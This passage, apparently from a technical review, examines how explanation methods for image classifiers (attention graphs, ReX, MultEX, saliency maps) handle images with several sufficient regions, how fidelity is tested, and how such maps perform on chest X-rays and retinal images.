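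This argument has a gap, because an existing network's predictions determined which pixels to keep, even in the test photographs. The arrangement of the pixels may therefore reveal what that network predicted, and a new network could learn to classify from the arrangement instead of the pixels' colours. Other networks can make little use of the remnants without retraining. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly.

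For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that ranks pixels by their gradients and masks many at once. The network they examined needed about 9% of a photograph, on average, to give the class a probability of 0.9. In one photograph classified as "pizza", these pixels were mainly around the edge of the plate and on the table behind it, and in one classified as "traffic light" they were in the sky.

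If the image is overdetermined, the table and the pizza can each be enough on their own, so the example doesn't show that the network made no use of the pizza. Which region is found also depends on the search. On CIFAR-10, one network's regions clustered along the bottom edge only because of how the algorithm broke ties. The pizza example is still worrying, because it shows that this network can be very confident when little of the pizza is visible.

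### Structured attention graphs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, avoid scattered pixels by dividing the picture into a 7 by 7 grid. They count a set of squares as a region if it keeps at least 90% of the original probability and no smaller part of it does. To find such sets they use a beam search, which develops several candidates at once:

1. Rank the 49 squares with a heat map, and make each of the top few squares (up to 15) a candidate.
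2. Extend every candidate in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-ranked squares that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the classifier on all the extended sets, and keep as many as there were candidates before, choosing those with the highest probabilities.
4. Repeat until the candidates reach 90% of the original probability.

With 15 candidates, each round tests at most 225 sets. The search took about 28 seconds per photograph, compared with 3 for Grad-CAM. About 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs had a region that was enough and covered at most ten squares, a fifth of the picture. Adding squares in Grad-CAM's order found such a region for only about half.

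A list of regions doesn't show which squares within them matter most, so Shitole and colleagues arrange the results in a structured attention graph. They pick three regions that overlap as little as possible and put them at the top. Below each region, they show what remains after removing each single square, along with the new probability, and they repeat this until the probability falls below 0.4. In one example, a network had misclassified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart. The graph showed that a fence and its reflection in the water gave "shopping cart" a probability of more than 0.83. The fence alone gave 0.52, and the reflection alone was not enough.

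They tested the graphs on 60 students in three groups, one that saw the graphs and two that each saw a different kind of heat map. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions, and judged which version the network would be more likely to put in the original class. Students with graphs chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 54% and 53% for the heat map groups, which is barely better than guessing. The students with graphs took longer, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which wasn't true of the others.

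The graph had an advantage in this test because it lists the network's probabilities for partly covered versions of the same photograph. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph. Another 40 students, who used versions without the highlighting or with only the three top regions, scored significantly lower. The result is good evidence that people can use the graphs to answer questions about one picture, but little evidence about whether they would understand the network's behaviour on the next one.

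Li, who helped to develop the graphs, notes in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) that such studies use few pictures because people tire quickly, so readers may suspect that the researchers picked the ones where their method works. In several of his group's studies, simple heat maps increased people's trust in a network but did not help them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

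### ReX: a ranking from random rectangles

A fixed grid can cut a small region in half or bury it in a large square. ReX, which Chockler and colleagues published in a journal in June 2026, uses rectangles that change from one run to the next:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles, and run the classifier on every combination of them.
2. Give each rectangle its sufficient responsibility (1 if it is enough alone, 1/2 if it needs one other, and so on).
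3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the class, and cut its rectangles into four again. If the combination has two rectangles, divide one while the other stays visible, then swap.
4. Continue until the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat from step 1 with new random cuts, 20 times by default. Each time, spread the responsibility of each piece evenly over its pixels. Average the results to get a map of the whole picture.
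6. Starting with a fully masked picture, restore pixels from the highest-ranked down until the class returns.

(The paper's definition and worked example use this form of responsibility, but its pseudocode seems to compute the other form, based on the smallest actual cause.)

Step 3 follows only the smallest combination, so a single run may well miss a second region. Repeating the run with different cuts gives other regions a chance to appear on the map. In a photograph of a bus with its middle hidden, the map developed two peaks, one on each side of the hidden part. The rear tyre alone was enough for "bus", but the front tyre needed a small piece of the rear one as well.

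Step 6 returns only one region, which may mix pixels from two peaks because the step takes the highest-ranked pixels wherever they are. But the map for one photograph of a starfish had four peaks, and Chockler and colleagues extracted a separate sufficient region from each.

### MultEX: searching the map

MultEX is a tool for extracting these separate regions. Chockler and colleagues describe the search as a searchlight moving over ReX's map:

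1. Place a circle at a random point and mask everything outside it.
2. If the class doesn't return, enlarge the circle a few times. If that fails, go back to the original size and move towards an area with a higher average responsibility.
3. Once the class returns, mask the pixels inside the circle as well, and restore them in order of responsibility until the class returns again. This removes most of the unnecessary pixels.
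4. Repeat with more circles, then keep the largest group of regions in which no two overlap by more than the user allows.

The overlap of two regions is twice the number of pixels they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. Two regions of 400 and 600 pixels that share 100 have an overlap of 200/1,000, or 0.2. Setting the overlap limit to 0 gives regions that share no pixels, as overdetermination requires.

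In one of Chockler and colleagues' examples, ResNet50 classifies a photograph of a tennis player as "racket". MultEX found three regions. Two contain part of the racket, and each gives the class a probability of about 0.23. The third is part of the player's shorts and gives a probability of 0.25.

Anyone who saw only one of the racket regions would think the network had recognised the racket. The necessity test might not reveal the problem either, because the racket is still visible when the shorts are covered. However, 0.25 is a low probability, and the shorts count as sufficient only because no other class scored higher when everything else was masked. A photograph of a player in similar shorts with no racket would better test whether the network makes this mistake in practice.

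An image can have a huge number of sufficient regions if they can overlap. No sufficient region can contain another, because the larger one would not be minimal. Emanuel Sperner proved that a collection of subsets of n things, none containing another, has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) members, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. This limit is 6 for four pixels and about 63 trillion for 49 squares.

Chockler and colleagues show that a classifier can reach this limit. Suppose it outputs "green" whenever at least half of the pixels are green. In a completely green picture, every set of half the pixels is a sufficient region, but no more than two of these regions can be chosen without overlap, because two halves use up the whole picture.

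### How common are several regions?

Chockler and colleagues ran MultEX on three collections of photographs with ResNet50, allowing no overlap. They did this once with regions that had to keep at least 90% of the original probability and once with regions that only had to keep the top label. These shares, worked out from their counts, are the photographs in which MultEX found more than one region:

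| Collection | Photographs | At least 90% of the probability | Same top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,923 | 48% | 92% |
| Pascal VOC | 1,449 | 36% | 80% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 45% | 84% |

So about half of ImageNet photographs are overdetermined, or nearly all of them, depending on what a region has to preserve. A hypothetical classifier shows why the difference is so large. Its probability depends on how many of six equally useful patches are visible, and the logit of that probability is −5 + 2 × (number of visible patches). With all six visible, the probability is 0.999.

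| What a region must preserve | Patches needed | Probability with that many | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the original probability | 4 | 0.95 | 1 |
| A probability above 0.5 | 3 | 0.73 | 2 |
| The top label, if every rival is below 0.2 | 2 | 0.27 | 3 |

A lower requirement makes each region smaller, so more of them fit into the picture without overlapping. When 1,000 classes share the probability, a class may need very little of it to rank first. The 90% figure is more relevant to why the network was so confident, while the other figure is more relevant to what would have been enough to get the same label.

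MultEX can miss regions, so the true shares at each threshold could be higher. But two separate regions can be parts of the same object, such as a racket.

The figures for attention graphs are harder to use, because two of Shitole and colleagues' tables conflict. Both cover the search with 15 candidates and no overlap allowed on VGG, an older network. In one table, the average is 1.87 regions per photograph and the most common number is two. In the other, 79% of photographs have one region, 15% have two and 3% have three or four, an average of about 1.2. The remaining 3% can't plausibly account for the difference. Both tables are still in the November 2021 revision.

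Chockler and colleagues ran the same method on ResNet50 and found more than one region in 30% of the ImageNet photographs, with an average of about 1.5 regions per photograph. At the same threshold, MultEX found more than one region in 48%, perhaps partly because its regions are not tied to a grid. MultEX's regions covered about 8% of the picture on average, compared with 14% for attention graphs.

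### Do attention graphs accept too much?

Chockler and colleagues object that attention graphs accept regions that don't explain the classification. The rule uses only the probability of the original class, so it may accept a region that the network would put in another class. For example, if a photograph gets 0.4 for "beagle", the rule accepts a region that gets 0.37 for "beagle" and 0.5 for "foxhound".

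At the usual 90% threshold, another class can rank above the original only if the network was unsure to begin with. If the original probability is above 0.56, a region that keeps 90% of it has more than 0.5, so no other class can rank higher. The problem is fairly small in Chockler and colleagues' own tests, where the original class ranked first at this threshold for 94% of the attention-graph results on ImageNet, 84% on Pascal VOC and 86% on ECSSD.

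They also lowered the threshold to 0.01, to bring the method closer to MultEX's default, and the share on ImageNet fell to 2%. At that threshold the regions were nearly meaningless, but Shitole and colleagues never proposed one so low.

Chockler and colleagues also object that attention graphs can produce thousands of explanations for one image, citing Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. The thousands in that paper are "sub-explanations", parts of a sufficient region that keep at least half of the original probability. Jiang and colleagues found only about 7 to 13 sufficient regions per image.

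MultEX's default rule is lax in a different way, since it accepted the tennis player's shorts at 0.25. The simplest solution is to require both the top label and 90% of the probability, as Chockler and colleagues did in their main comparison.

### Which networks accept several regions?

Jiang and colleagues used the beam search to compare networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They distinguish two ways a network can handle a partly hidden object. A "disjunctive" network can recognise the object from any of several small regions, so if one is hidden it can use another. A "compositional" network adds up evidence from many parts, so hiding one part lowers the probability only a little. Sub-explanations measure compositional behaviour, because a compositional network still gives a fairly high probability when parts of a region are missing.

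| Network | Type | Regions per photograph | Squares per region | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | The same design, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Newer convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
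| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Distilled transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

The regions here may overlap, so the counts are much higher than MultEX's. A distilled transformer is trained to imitate another network, in this case a convolutional one.

Jiang and colleagues describe traditional convolutional networks and distilled transformers as disjunctive. The description fits distilled transformers well, since they have many small regions and few sub-explanations, but it fits traditional convolutional networks less well because they have the fewest regions. ResNet50 gained more than four regions per photograph from newer training methods alone.

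To find out why some networks have so many sub-explanations, Jiang and colleagues retrained two of them with different kinds of normalisation, the step that keeps a network's internal numbers within a manageable range. Batch normalisation adjusts each internal channel separately, while layer normalisation adjusts all the channels together. Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the number of sub-explanations from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt-T, and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin-T. Reducing the area that each step of the network covers had a smaller effect, cutting the number by about 40%.

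Normalisation therefore seems to be the main influence on how gradually the probability falls as parts disappear. It isn't clear that it affects the number of regions. The two versions of ConvNeXt-T both had 9.31 regions per photograph, and the regions were almost the same size in both versions.

The replacement value matters about as much. Jiang and colleagues used blur for their main results. When they used grey instead, the number of sub-explanations for Swin-T fell from 7,268 to 1,374. Its regions also became smaller than ResNet50's (7.0 squares against 7.7), reversing the order in the table. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T still had several times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50, and LeViT-256 still had the most regions of the four networks tested this way.

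All these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison may not hold for current ones. The ReX results, for networks from the same period, are partly consistent with the comparison. On ImageNet, the average sufficient region covered 3.3% of the image for ResNet50 and 2.9% for a large ConvNeXt, but 16.9% for a transformer trained without distillation. MultEX also found fewer separate regions for that transformer than for the other two.

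## Fidelity: whether an explanation matches the classifier

Two explanation methods can highlight different parts of the same image, so people need a way to check them. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the classifier's behaviour when the classifier is tested, while localisation is how closely it matches the area a person would point to. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, although researchers often treat them as the same thing.

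### A good map of a bad classifier

Suppose a hospital prints a text marker on its X-rays, and most of its patients in a classifier's training data had pneumonia. A new X-ray shows both the marker and a shadow on the lung, and a doctor outlines the shadow. The classifier gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.95 for this X-ray. Covering the marker lowers it to 0.08, while covering the shadow lowers it only to 0.94.

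| Region the map highlights | Fall in probability when covered | Overlap with the doctor's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.87 | 0 |
| Shadow | 0.01 | 1 |

The map of the marker is the correct one, but it can be expected to get the worst possible localisation score. Anyone who chose between the maps by localisation would pick the other one and wrongly conclude that the classifier was using the lungs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly from the road, a map that correctly shows this gets a lower localisation score because it highlights areas outside the car.

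A poor localisation score can therefore mean that the map or the classifier is wrong. Once other tests have shown that the map is faithful, a poor score suggests a fault in the classifier. The 27% lead that White and colleagues report for CLEAR Image is a localisation result, so it doesn't settle whether the explanations are faithful.

Chockler and colleagues also count overlap with human outlines as a sign of quality. They extracted a region from each tool's ranking by adding pixels until the classifier gave the original class again. On the Pascal VOC photographs, 64% of the average ReX region for ResNet50 lay inside the outlined object, compared with 30% for LIME. Both tools' regions were enough for the classifier, so the difference in overlap is about which regions people would prefer.

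### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that needs no human outlines. It goes like this:

1. Rank the pixels or segments by importance score.
2. For the deletion curve, remove them from the picture in that order, and record the probability after each step.
3. For the insertion curve, start with a blank or blurred picture and restore them in the same order.
4. Measure the area under each curve. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

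If we add two irrelevant segments to EITHER and BOTH, the two simple classifiers from the discussion of importance scores, a perfect map for each ranks the left and right segments first.

| Segments removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER, deletion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| EITHER, insertion | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
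| BOTH, deletion | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| BOTH, insertion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Each area is the average of the curve's height over the four steps. For the first row, that is (0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.38.

With EITHER, the deletion curve stays flat until both segments are gone, but the insertion curve rises immediately. The deletion area for this picture is at least 0.38 for any map.

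A worse map might rank the left segment first but miss the right segment and put it last. With EITHER, this map's deletion area is 0.87, much worse than before, but its insertion area is still 0.87. With BOTH, the deletion area stays at 0.13 and the insertion area drops from 0.62 to 0.13. Insertion therefore can't be used to detect that a map has missed a second sufficient region, and deletion can't be used to detect that it has missed half of a joint cause.

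This matters for maps designed to show only one region. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes SEAMS, a method that looks for the least evidence that preserves a prediction. When a photograph contains several objects of the same class, SEAMS marks only a small subset, because one is enough. It still had the highest insertion scores in the paper's comparison on two transformers.

Both curves also depend on the replacement value. Petsiuk and colleagues use blur for insertion, because a classifier might label an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred area contained. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports results for several replacements. For one method on one network, switching from black to blur raised the deletion area from 0.12 to 0.18 and the insertion area from 0.57 to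 0.63. Scores from papers that used different replacements are therefore not comparable.

### Is deletion a fair test?

Chockler and colleagues argue that a large deletion area reflects how the classifier treats a particular picture, and not how good the map is. ReX's map of the starfish with four sufficient regions had an insertion area of 0.97, which is very good, but a deletion area of 0.32. A photograph of a bison with only one important region had a deletion area of 0.10. (They divide each curve by the probability of the whole picture, so an insertion area can exceed 1.)

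Chockler and colleagues are right about comparisons between pictures, since even a perfect map has an area of 0.38 for EITHER and 0.13 for BOTH. But when several tools explain the same picture, the lowest possible area is the same for all of them. They also say that the area can stay low only if the map contains no information about further regions. The worked example contradicts this, because removing the information about the second segment raised the area from 0.38 to 0.87.

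Their own results suggest a different problem. These are averages for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Tool | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GradientShap | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.01 |

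GradientShap, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, did best on deletion and poorly on insertion. Grad-CAM and RISE did worse than ReX on deletion, and LIME did about the same. Since these three tools return a single explanation, their results are evidence against the idea that ReX scored badly on deletion because its maps show several regions.

Kernel SHAP's insertion and deletion areas are almost equal, as they would be for a random ranking, because removing pixels at random and restoring them at random produce the same kinds of picture if the replacement value is the same. The two areas are also nearly equal on the other two networks, so Kernel SHAP's rankings here were probably close to random, but its deletion area was still lower than ReX's.

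The likely reason is that scattered gaps damage the whole picture, while removing one compact area leaves the rest intact. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently may have adversarial effects. Deleting single pixels therefore seems to favour scattered maps, whether or not they show what the classifier used. This is a good reason to distrust these deletion scores, but Chockler and colleagues give a different one.

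There is still a case for deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers it because the classifier's first few inputs are close to the real picture, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. Deletion is also the only one of the two curves that penalises a map for missing a redundant region. Removing whole segments and comparing each map with a random ranking of the same segments would be more informative.

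ReX's lead on insertion isn't universal either. On the transformer, LIME had the highest insertion area on all four collections of photographs.

### Randomising the network

In 2018 many researchers still judged saliency maps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the classifier at all.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so its saliency maps ought to change. The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

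Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. So did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a classifier.

After randomisation, the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was no longer related to the original. Someone looking only at the map's brightness could easily have missed this.

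Later work made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation also passed on specially designed pictures containing several objects. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the network's parameters. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation.

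According to Jiang and colleagues, this research shows that most gradient-based methods mainly detect edges. This overstates the findings, since plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the original tests. Researchers still use the tests on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

A method can pass and still miss important segments. Removing one segment at a time uses only the classifier's outputs, so its scores depend on the classifier by construction, but for EITHER it gives both important segments a score of zero.

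### What importance scores can't tell us

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods can do no better than guessing at some basic questions about a classifier. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete. Its scores add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for a baseline.
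- The method is linear. If the classifier's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole classifier.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the range we are asking about.
- The classifier could be any member of a rich family of functions. The family must include functions that behave in any way we choose near the picture and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

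Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, are complete and linear.

A case with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the feature is 0.8 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for the picture and 0.4 for the baseline. Completeness requires the feature's score to be the difference between the outputs, 0.5. But the output could still be rising at 0.8, or it could have peaked at 0.7 and be falling. A small increase in the feature would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second, although the score is the same in both. With more features, the same argument applies to classifiers whose output depends on only one of them.

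The theorem covers any rule that uses only the score to choose between two behaviours. If the rule detects the first behaviour with a probability of at least 0.9 for every classifier that has it, then for some classifiers with the second behaviour it gives a false alarm with a probability of about 0.9 or more. Without further assumptions, then, we can't infer from a positive score that increasing a feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the output ignores the feature.

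This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may not be as hard to explain as the invented functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on each of several datasets. On three datasets of small images, integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies) and LIME, none of which the theorem covers. On tabular data, these simpler methods sometimes did much better. However, the image tests only involved changes to single pixels, and scores for large segments might be more informative.

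The theorem also doesn't apply directly when a method either keeps or replaces each segment, because each segment then has only two possible values. Comparing EITHER and BOTH supports a similar point without the theorem, since their Shapley values are identical but removing one segment changes the class only in BOTH.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the classifier many times to find out. For the hospital's marker, that means altering the marker and watching the output. They prove that this works if there is a known limit, L, on how steeply the output can change. Suppose we vary one feature over a range of width δ and want to detect any effect of size ε. Then n random tests never give a false alarm, and they find the effect with a probability of at least

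1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, 22 tests are enough for a probability of 90%. In the paper's example, a ten-pixel watermark requires roughly 20,000 tests. The guarantee depends on an accurate value of L, which is hard to establish for a large network.

### Small errors at chosen points

CLEAR Image calculates fidelity errors only for the counterfactual sets. A small error shows that the equation is accurate for one perturbed image, but does not by itself guarantee that it is accurate for others.

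Kernel SHAP's equation for EITHER, for example, has a fidelity error of zero, because the only counterfactual set is the pair of segments and the equation is exactly right when both are replaced. But when only one of the segments is visible, the equation predicts 0.50 instead of 0.99, so it is wrong on the two images that show the overdetermination.

Testing an equation on perturbed images chosen at random gives a limited guarantee. If it has no error above 0.1 on 300 random images not used to fit it, we can be 95% confident that it has such errors on fewer than 1% of images chosen in the same way. Twelve segments give 4,096 possible images, 1% of which is about 41. Those 41 could include all twelve images that keep only one original segment, which are the images that CLEAR Image's claims about sufficient causes depend on.

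### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark with known answers would settle many of these arguments, but it is hard to build one from real photographs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that an outline of the bird in a photograph may not be the correct explanation, because the network may also use the background. The paper instead places coloured circles, squares and triangles on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with different scenes for training and testing. The network then has little reason to use the background, so the benchmark treats the shape as the correct explanation. This is reasonable, but a network may need only two corners to recognise a square, and an accurate map showing just those corners would score lower.

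Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the true label from those that influence the classifier, and measure only the second. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with six parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. Because the training pictures include birds with missing parts, removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar picture, which largely avoids the problem of replacement values. They extend the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables, and report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested.

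However, their definition of the right answer can be misleading when evidence is redundant. A part's true importance is the fall in the classifier's output when that part alone is removed. If a bird's beak and its wings are each enough to identify its class, both have a true importance of zero, and a map that highlights them would score lower on the benchmark. Such cases may well occur, since the 50 classes use only a small share of the possible combinations of parts.

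Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, build redundancy into their benchmark, ANDOR, which uses short lists of values instead of pictures. Logical rules determine the class. One positive input is enough to make an OR rule true, as in EITHER, while an AND rule requires every input, as in BOTH. Each list also contains irrelevant inputs, which never affect the class. A method fails on an example if it scores an input that the rule needs lower than an irrelevant one.

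Schwenke and Atzmueller tested 14 explanation methods on small networks, focusing on networks that had learned the rules perfectly. Their earlier study with ANDOR found that every method missed some of the relevant information. In the new tests, many methods had more trouble when all the inputs were needed than when some were redundant. This may be partly because the redundant case is easier to pass, since they require only one of two redundant inputs to count as relevant.

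They also remove the lowest-ranked inputs first, because removing the highest-ranked first unfairly penalizes a map that shows only one of several redundant inputs. But removing the lowest-ranked first produces the same series of inputs as insertion, in reverse, so it can't show that a map has missed a redundant input. Their second measure can, because it counts every relevant input that scores too low.

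A method could also score well on a benchmark without reflecting the classifier if the correct regions are the most eye-catching ones. *Feature salience* (2026) compared five methods with plain edge detection on pictures with and without watermarks. It concludes that visually prominent features influence the explanations more than features that are informative for the task. For the same reason, a saliency map that highlights a hospital marker doesn't prove that the classifier uses the marker.

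Other recent tests create a different kind of redundancy by adding copies of a feature to tabular data. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) expects a reliable method not to favour one of two identical features arbitrarily, and criticises SHAP because it may score them unequally. But unequal scores are correct if the classifier uses only one of the copies. In *MCIR* (2026), a copy gets a score of zero because it adds nothing once the original is known. If the method treats the two alike, both scores fall to zero as the copy becomes exact, much as neither vandal's rock passes the but-for test.

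## Explanations of medical image decisions

Diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that threatens sight, can leave small bleeds and deposits all over the retina. If a few of them are enough for a classifier to output "diseased", covering any one will not change that output. Chest X-rays can also show disease in several places.

Medical images have a natural foil. A doctor who asks about a diagnosis often wants to know why the result wasn't "healthy", and a healthy version of the same patient is easy to imagine. Mistakes about what a classifier relies on are also more dangerous here than with photographs of birds. A classifier that recognises pneumonia by a hospital's text marker may fail at the next hospital, leaving patients untreated.

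### Locating disease on chest X-rays

Clinical researchers have used saliency maps to locate disease, although the maps were not originally meant for that. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight gradient-based methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one showing pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the other showing pneumonia.

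They compared each map with the marked area of disease at every brightness cut-off. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect map.

| What does the locating | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
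| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all the marked areas in the training data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row takes no account of the X-ray in question, because it always highlights the places where the disease tends to be. XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than this on either collection. (The networks in the last row had an advantage, since they learned from X-rays with the disease already marked.)

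After Arun and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers, XRAI's maps were still more similar to the originals than the maps of two different X-rays are to each other. This is presumably because XRAI colours whole segments, whose outlines come from the image and not from the network. A method can therefore do well at localisation partly for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

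Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two sets of maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the pneumothorax maps scored 0.643 for XRAI and only 0.176 for SmoothGrad, while two networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.976. Arun and colleagues count low agreement against a method, but the maps should differ if the networks rely on different evidence. That could easily happen when an X-ray is overdetermined, because one network may respond mainly to the left patch of fluid and the other to the right.

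*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on X-rays from CheXpert, the dataset that White and colleagues used for CLEAR Image. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human score for comparison with the saliency maps.

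Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but in the July 2022 preprint its average overlap with the first outlines was 26.6% lower than the second group's. Its brightest point fell inside an outline 29.4% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The difference in overlap varied widely by condition. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

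A classifier can also recognise a finding very well even if its map locates that finding badly. The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, more reliably than most other findings, but Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. We would expect a larger gap for findings in several places if some of the X-rays were overdetermined, since a classifier that needs only one patch may not respond to the others. But the map could also be at fault. Saporta and colleagues turned each map into an outline by applying a brightness cut-off, which may have removed a fainter second patch. They say it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is responsible. Covering the patches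 separately and then together would help to distinguish these explanations.

The choice of score also matters. If an image has two equal patches and the map covers one exactly, the overlap is 0.5, but the map's brightest point still counts as a complete success.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a test of fidelity, which none of these localisation scores measures. A chest X-ray classifier is given only the share of the picture that a map ranks highest, and the score is the area under the curve of the classifier's output as that share grows. Guided integrated gradients scored 0.735 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.711. A random choice of pixels scored 0.683, better than the other five methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.594.

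The paper advises caution with this test because the maps that looked most focused did badly. That reasoning seems backwards, since a fidelity test is meant to check maps that look convincing. A better reason for caution is that the test may favour scattered pixels, as deletion scores do. All four methods that highlight compact areas scored below random. Randomly chosen pixels give the network a thin sample of the whole chest, which may be more useful to it than one complete patch surrounded by nothing.

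### The same patient, healthy and diseased

A counterfactual image shows what would have to change, as well as where. Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, an early method for medical images by Sumedha Singla and colleagues, trains a generator to alter a picture until a particular classifier changes its output. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) uses an autoencoder instead. It shifts the compressed version of a chest X-ray and decodes the result. A series of these shifts makes an animation from the original X-ray to the counterfactual.

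Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, used StyleGAN to change features of chest X-rays, and radiologists assessed whether the changes were relevant. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) describes an earlier study of generated X-rays in which radiologists first listed the signs they use to diagnose each disease, and only then recorded which signs appeared in the images. This order makes their judgement more reliable, because someone who sees the images first can too easily find a medical reason for whatever has changed.

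Another approach is to change a measurable feature of the image. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* describes a diffusion model that alters the shape and position of vertebrae and discs by chosen amounts. The classifier's probability of disease rose steadily as the abnormality became more severe. This comes closer than a single counterfactual to the equation Woodward asks for, because it shows how the classifier's output depends on the size of the change.

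Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of realism, using retinal photographs. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, they trained a diffusion model on the photographs and used classifiers to steer its images towards "healthy" or "diseased". They then ran two experiments with specialists.

In the first, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time and tried to pick out the generated one. They were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the images came from an older method that uses no generative model, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time, because that method tended to hide lesions behind artificial-looking blood vessels.

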